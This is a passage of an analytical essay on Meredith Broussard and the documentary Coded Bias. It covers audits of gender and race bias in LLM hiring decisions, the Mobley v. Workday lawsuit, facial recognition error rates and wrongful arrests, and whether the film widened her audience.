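Broussard's position outside the film is more moderate than her lines in it. She told Analytics India Magazine that whether it is possible to make technology less biased depends on the context. She recommends auditing algorithms for discrimination and, following the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, assuming that automated systems discriminate by default and looking for how they do it. She also says that computers are bad at context, so for some decisions, such as who gets into college and who gets a mortgage, "we shouldn't be using computers, and that is okay".

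This is a reasonable reply to Li and colleagues and to Cowgill, since a good result with one company's records does not make every use acceptable. But she offers no general test for telling acceptable uses from unacceptable ones, and admits that there are no universal guidelines yet. Refusing to use the computer also returns the decision to people, who are not always good at context either. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. For hiring, it seems better to compare each model with the people it would replace, and to refuse it when it does worse or when nobody will allow the comparison.

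### Audits of language models

Researchers have long tested employers for bias by sending made-up applications that differ only in the name, but this is slow, and employers tire of it. Researchers can run the same test on a language model tens of thousands of times.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 large language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented pairs of candidates with the same education and work history but different names. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a telephone interview. The comparison by sex covered 13 models, with 48,048 pairs for each.

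The oldest model, GPT-3.5, accepted men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Of the twelve later models, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap. On race, GPT-3.5 favoured names that Americans associate with white people by 2.12 points, more than the 1.6 points an earlier experiment found among human recruiters at large American companies. The later models either showed no significant gap or favoured names associated with Black people, by up to 3.01 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by gender or race.

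Other audits mostly found a preference in the same direction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, cites David Rozado's comparison of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models chose women more often than men. The paper also suggests that the direction may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job description.

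Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested both hiring and pay in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave 120 real résumés to older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and varied the names or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. But most offered women less money, although the gap across all industries was under three cents on the dollar. Telling the models to be fair or to explain their reasons did not reliably remove the differences.

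So a model can learn from a world that discriminates against women without discriminating against them itself. Gao and colleagues suspect that the change came from the later stages of training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour, but they did not test this. They do not consider a preference for women fair either. The pay result is closer to what Broussard would predict.

However, these audits would miss much of what went wrong at Amazon. They keep the rest of the résumé identical, which is the right way to isolate a reaction to a name. But Amazon's tool reacted to differences between men's and women's résumés, including the verbs they used. A language model could give names no weight and still rate résumés higher for using verbs such as "executed" and "captured."

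### Mobley v. Workday

Employers' own systems are harder to test from outside. In 2018, ACLU lawyer Rachel Goodman told Dastin that suing over automated hiring could be exceedingly difficult because candidates might never know an employer had used it. The main American case on the subject, *Mobley v. Workday*, has run into this problem.

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. He and the other plaintiffs allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Much of the case depends on disparate impact, the legal principle that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim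 Class Action*, she reasoned that whether the system disadvantages people over 40 is a common question, however much weight each employer gives to its recommendations.

Workday then argued that federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected this argument in 2026, as HR Dive reported. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she also let claims under California law go ahead in June, and in July refused to let Workday immediately appeal the age question.

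More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked Lin on 10 November 2026 to break up that group and refuse the wider class action, which could cover millions of applicants. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and says that for most of those 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same silence and rejections from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on the disputed features as from 112 that had. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over contain no ages.

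These are one side's arguments. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates.

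## Did the film widen Broussard's audience?

The film probably widened Broussard's audience, though by less than her biographies might suggest. Before *Coded Bias* reached cinemas, she already had a prize-winning book, an appearance before Congress and a well-rehearsed set of arguments. The film gave hosts a reason to invite her and a quick way to introduce her. It is hard to say how many new readers or listeners this brought, because interest in biased software was also growing for other reasons.

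### Her audience before the film

*Artificial Unintelligence* won a PROSE award, a prize for scholarly publishing, and the Hacker Prize of the Society for the History of Technology. AIhub's *The Good Robot Podcast* (2023) says the book "made waves" by describing AI as fancy maths, but this is a notice promoting an interview with her. Broussard writes in her thesis that she spoke at United Nations headquarters in May 2019. That October she testified to a House task force on AI, at a hearing about banks' use of cloud computing.

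She had also reached people with no professional interest in AI. In August 2019 Jonathan Van Ness, a presenter of the Netflix makeover series *Queer Eye*, interviewed her on the podcast Getting Curious. Broussard brought a Raspberry Pi, a small bare circuit board, to show that a computer is a machine for doing maths. She called Hollywood's AI "totally imaginary" and real AI "just math", phrases she also uses in the film, which premiered five months later. So the film brought an explanation she was already giving to a larger audience.

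More invitations followed in 2020, before the film's general release. Critical Race Digital Studies, an NYU centre Broussard helped to run, lists a *Los Angeles Times* column on the failure of technology at the Iowa caucuses and a OneZero item on making Silicon Valley less racist. The OneZero item also featured Safiya Noble, author of *Algorithms of Oppression*. In July the podcast Radical AI and the organisation All Tech Is Human hosted both women for Radical AI's *Data Discrimination & Algorithmic Bias* (2020).

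### A reason to invite her back

The same two organisers hosted Broussard again on 18 November 2020, this time with Kantayya and Timnit Gebru, for Radical AI's *Coded Bias, AI, and the Future of Civil Rights* (2020), a panel celebrating the film's New York opening. Nine days later the machine learning podcast TWIML AI released *An Exploration of Coded Bias* (2020), a discussion with Broussard, Kantayya and Deborah Raji. Most listeners presumably cared about AI already, so the panels probably did little to widen her audience.

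The March 2021 Cascade PBS conversation was more likely to reach people new to Broussard's work. The Seattle news site Crosscut held the event, and the podcast version, *How algorithms and AI may threaten civil rights*, introduces her as "one of the expert voices from the film".

Van Ness interviewed Broussard again on 18 May 2021, six weeks after the film came to Netflix, for the Getting Curious episode *We're Being Watched. Now What?* (2021). Van Ness congratulated her on a "gorgeous" Netflix debut and said that very few guests had come back. But Van Ness also remembered her from 2019, and had since chosen ordinary window blinds over automatic ones to avoid technochauvinism. The film may have prompted the second invitation, but Van Ness had picked up her idea without it.

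By the end of 2021, Broussard had given a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. TWIML AI then interviewed her without Kantayya or Raji for *Building Public Interest Technology with Meredith Broussard* (2022), which covered the keynote and her next book.

### What she could say with more time

These events let Broussard discuss ideas that the film leaves out. At the Cascade PBS event she could talk about technochauvinism by name and recommend "the right tool for the task". Her standard example is a book in the hands of a child, which comes from her investigation of Philadelphia's schools. She had first planned to build a computer system to help pupils pass standardised tests. Then she found that the companies that wrote the tests also published the textbooks, which the pupils needed and the schools could not afford.

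On Getting Curious, she also illustrated the difference between mathematical and social fairness by describing fights with her little brother over the last cookie. A computer would give each child half. But a real cookie breaks into a big half and a little half, so she would take the big one and let him choose what they watched on television, which both children thought was fair.

At the Cascade PBS event, Broussard was asked about recognising people in masks and went on to discuss emotion detection, software that is supposed to read feelings from faces. She called it "computational phrenology", after the pseudoscience of judging people's minds by measuring their skulls. The term suits software that is supposed to pick good employees by their expressions. It goes too far for software that only labels a smile as a smile, since expressions carry some information about feelings, whereas skull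 measurements carry none about character. Inferring a feeling from the smile is the weak step, because people also smile when they are nervous or polite.

The host suggested that the spread of algorithms was inevitable, and Broussard disagreed. She named six cities that had banned police use of facial recognition: Berkeley and Oakland in California, and Somerville, Brookline, Northampton and Cambridge in Massachusetts. She wanted laws like these because individual tricks, such as make-up that confuses the cameras, protect only the person who uses them.

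### Has facial recognition "never worked"?

Earlier in the same conversation, Kantayya described the London police stopping a 14-year-old boy. Broussard replied that the technology doesn't work and "has never worked". She then attacked the fantasy that cameras and computers could make objective decisions for us, so she may have meant that the technology has never delivered fair policing. But as a claim about matching faces, the remark was too strong in 2021 and is plainly wrong now.

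*Gender Shades* did not cover face-matching software. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, found that most of the face-matching algorithms it tested performed better on some demographic groups than on others. The results depended on the algorithm, the data and the use. Broussard therefore had good evidence of bias in the technology, but not good evidence that it fails everywhere.

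Accuracy has continued to improve. In July 2024 Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers* reported that match rates in NIST's tests were still rising overall. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced top results in the agency's latest identification test, which included searches among 12 million identities. The company said that its errors on border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, and claimed a top-tier result for fairness in false matches. Sellers naturally choose favorable results to publicize, and a police force can't learn from a high rank how large the remaining gap between groups is.

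NIST's *FRTE Demographics* tracks how false negatives and false positives in facial recognition vary by age, sex and race. A false negative occurs when the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive occurs when it matches photographs of two different people. In a police investigation, a false negative may let a culprit escape, and a false positive may lead officers to the wrong person.

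Even very accurate face recognition software can produce false positives when it searches a large database. Suppose it wrongly matches two strangers only once in 10 million comparisons, and the police search 12 million people, none of whom is the culprit. They will get 1.2 false matches on average, and at least one about 70% of the time. If the error rate for some group were ten times higher, a search among 12 million members of that group would produce about 12 false matches. The police can reduce this number by requiring a closer match, but they will then miss more culprits. If they ask only for the most similar face, the software will always return somebody.

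### From a match to an arrest

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at more than a dozen. These figures include only known cases, and calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches the police ran. The individual cases are more informative because they show what the police did with a match.

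Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, so anyone who compared the footage with Woodruff could have seen the mistake.

In July 2025, US marshals arrested a 50-year-old Tennessee grandmother at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that her complaint alleges the police treated the facial recognition match as enough to arrest her, without corroborating evidence.

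Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit against the detective. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to Osorio's complaint, the department's own policy treated a match only as a lead, so a written policy may not be enough to prevent such arrests.

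Better software would prevent some of these mistakes. In her Cambridge talk, *Meredith Broussard, Confronting Race, Gender and Ability Bias in Tech* (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, 2023), Broussard says it is "absolutely true" that more varied training pictures make facial recognition more accurate. But she still opposes letting the police use it, because they disproportionately target poor communities and communities of colour that they already watch too closely.

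This is a better argument than "It has never worked", because it doesn't depend on the error rate. If the police watch some neighbourhoods too much, more accurate cameras could make the problem worse. But an accurate search can also identify a violent offender or help clear an innocent suspect, and her remarks on policing leave out these benefits. The wrongful arrests support requiring independent evidence, and holding officers liable when they arrest without it, more clearly than they support a complete ban.

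Regulators can also ban a particular company from using facial recognition. They barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using it in its shops for five years after false matches led staff to confront customers and search an 11-year-old girl. The regulators noted more false positives in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

### Where *More Than a Glitch* came from

Broussard's second book, *More Than a Glitch* (2023), develops the argument about bias that she makes briefly in the film. She thinks companies too often treat racist or sexist results as glitches, small passing errors that a programmer can patch, when the cause lies in the design of the system or in the society that produced its data.

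The book covers much more than facial recognition. One of its subjects, which she also described in Cambridge, is a formula for kidney function that adjusted Black patients' scores. The adjustment made their kidneys seem healthier, so they had to be sicker than other patients to join the waiting list for a transplant. The United States changed the calculation after doctors and patients campaigned against it.

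For another chapter, Broussard tested an AI on her own scans. She had noticed a note on her medical chart that an AI had read her mammogram, and after her treatment for breast cancer she wanted to know what it had found. She obtained her scans with some difficulty and ran them through an open-source program that an NYU colleague had made. She told Radical AI in 2023 that the program drew a red box around the area she knew to be cancerous. It also gave a score of about 0.2, which she at first took to mean a 20% chance of cancer. The program worked, but she had expected something more dramatic, like a scene from *Grey's Anatomy*.

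In the thesis, Broussard says the book came partly from the film. Audiences asked about AI's founders, and she then discussed them on screen, which left her curious why the idea "landed with people". That curiosity made her more interested in the history of science. The pandemic then led her to think about people's faith in technology and how it fails them.

She had given Radical AI a simpler account two years earlier. Her conversations with audiences of her first book kept returning to race and gender, and she realised she had more to say about both, and about disability. She did not mention the film in that answer.

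One chapter of the book certainly began before the film. Broussard told Van Ness in May 2021 that their 2019 conversation had given her the idea for a chapter on gender in databases. As a multiracial child, she had found it painful to fill in forms that had no box for her, and she realised that non-binary people have the same experience. The book already had a title when she said this, six weeks after the film reached Netflix, so Netflix viewers are very unlikely to have inspired it. These accounts are compatible, but live audiences appear to have mattered more than the film.

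### Other reasons for the attention

The protests after George Floyd's murder in 2020 were another major reason companies restricted facial recognition. That June, IBM said it would stop its work on the technology, Microsoft stopped selling it to police, and Amazon announced a one-year pause. Broussard told Van Ness that these decisions had "come out of the movie and out of Joy's work", but the film had not yet opened in cinemas. Kantayya gave a more convincing explanation at the Cascade PBS event. She said the research had been public for almost two years before the companies acted, and she credited the protests with connecting the research to police treatment of Black people.

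Gebru left Google within weeks of the November panel, after a dispute over a paper on the biases of language models. Her departure made news well beyond the field. Van Ness had read about it and brought it up with Broussard in 2021.

Then ChatGPT came out in November 2022, four months before *More Than a Glitch*. Undark's *Why AI Needs to Be Calibrated for Bias* (2023) opens with a question about ChatGPT and GPT-4, and journalists looking for a critic who could explain AI in plain language had good reason to call Broussard that spring. The book would have brought her interviews anyway, since she had already discussed it with the investigative journalist Julia Angwin for The Markup the year before it was published.

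The film appears in many introductions to Broussard. In the *Guardian* interview *AI expert Meredith Broussard*, Corbyn (2023) mentions her first book and then the film, as did her host in Cambridge. The biography on Broussard's website includes the film's Emmy and NAACP Image Award nominations. But the hosts of Radical AI, who had held the panel for the New York opening, did not mention the film when they introduced her in 2023.

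Her second Netflix documentary, *Unknown: Killer Robots*, may be a more direct result. Its makers could easily have seen her in *Coded Bias*, though they could also have found her through her books. Her NYU biography lists the film, but she is not among the four cast members Common Sense Media lists, so her part may be small. In 2019 she told Van Ness that "killer robots are not coming", meaning the kind in films. The documentary is about military machines that might select their own targets.

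The "Impact" section of Broussard's thesis never mentions *Coded Bias*. This is weak evidence against the film's influence, because she was submitting her books for a doctorate, not her screen appearances. She reports more than 200 talks and interviews in six years but does not break them down by year. She also counts 375 scholarly publications that use the word "technochauvinism", which the film can have done little to spread, since nobody says it on screen. For the excerpts from *More Than a Glitch*, she cites the monthly readerships of *WIRED* (30 million) and *TIME* (more than 120 million), but only some of those people will have read the excerpts.

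Netflix viewing figures would not show whether the film widened Broussard's audience, because somebody can watch all of it without learning her name. Weekly sales of *Artificial Unintelligence* around the film's Netflix release on 5 April 2021, or visits to her Wikipedia page, would be better evidence. Even a sharp rise would have to be compared with figures for similar critics who were not in the film, because the news was drawing attention to them too.
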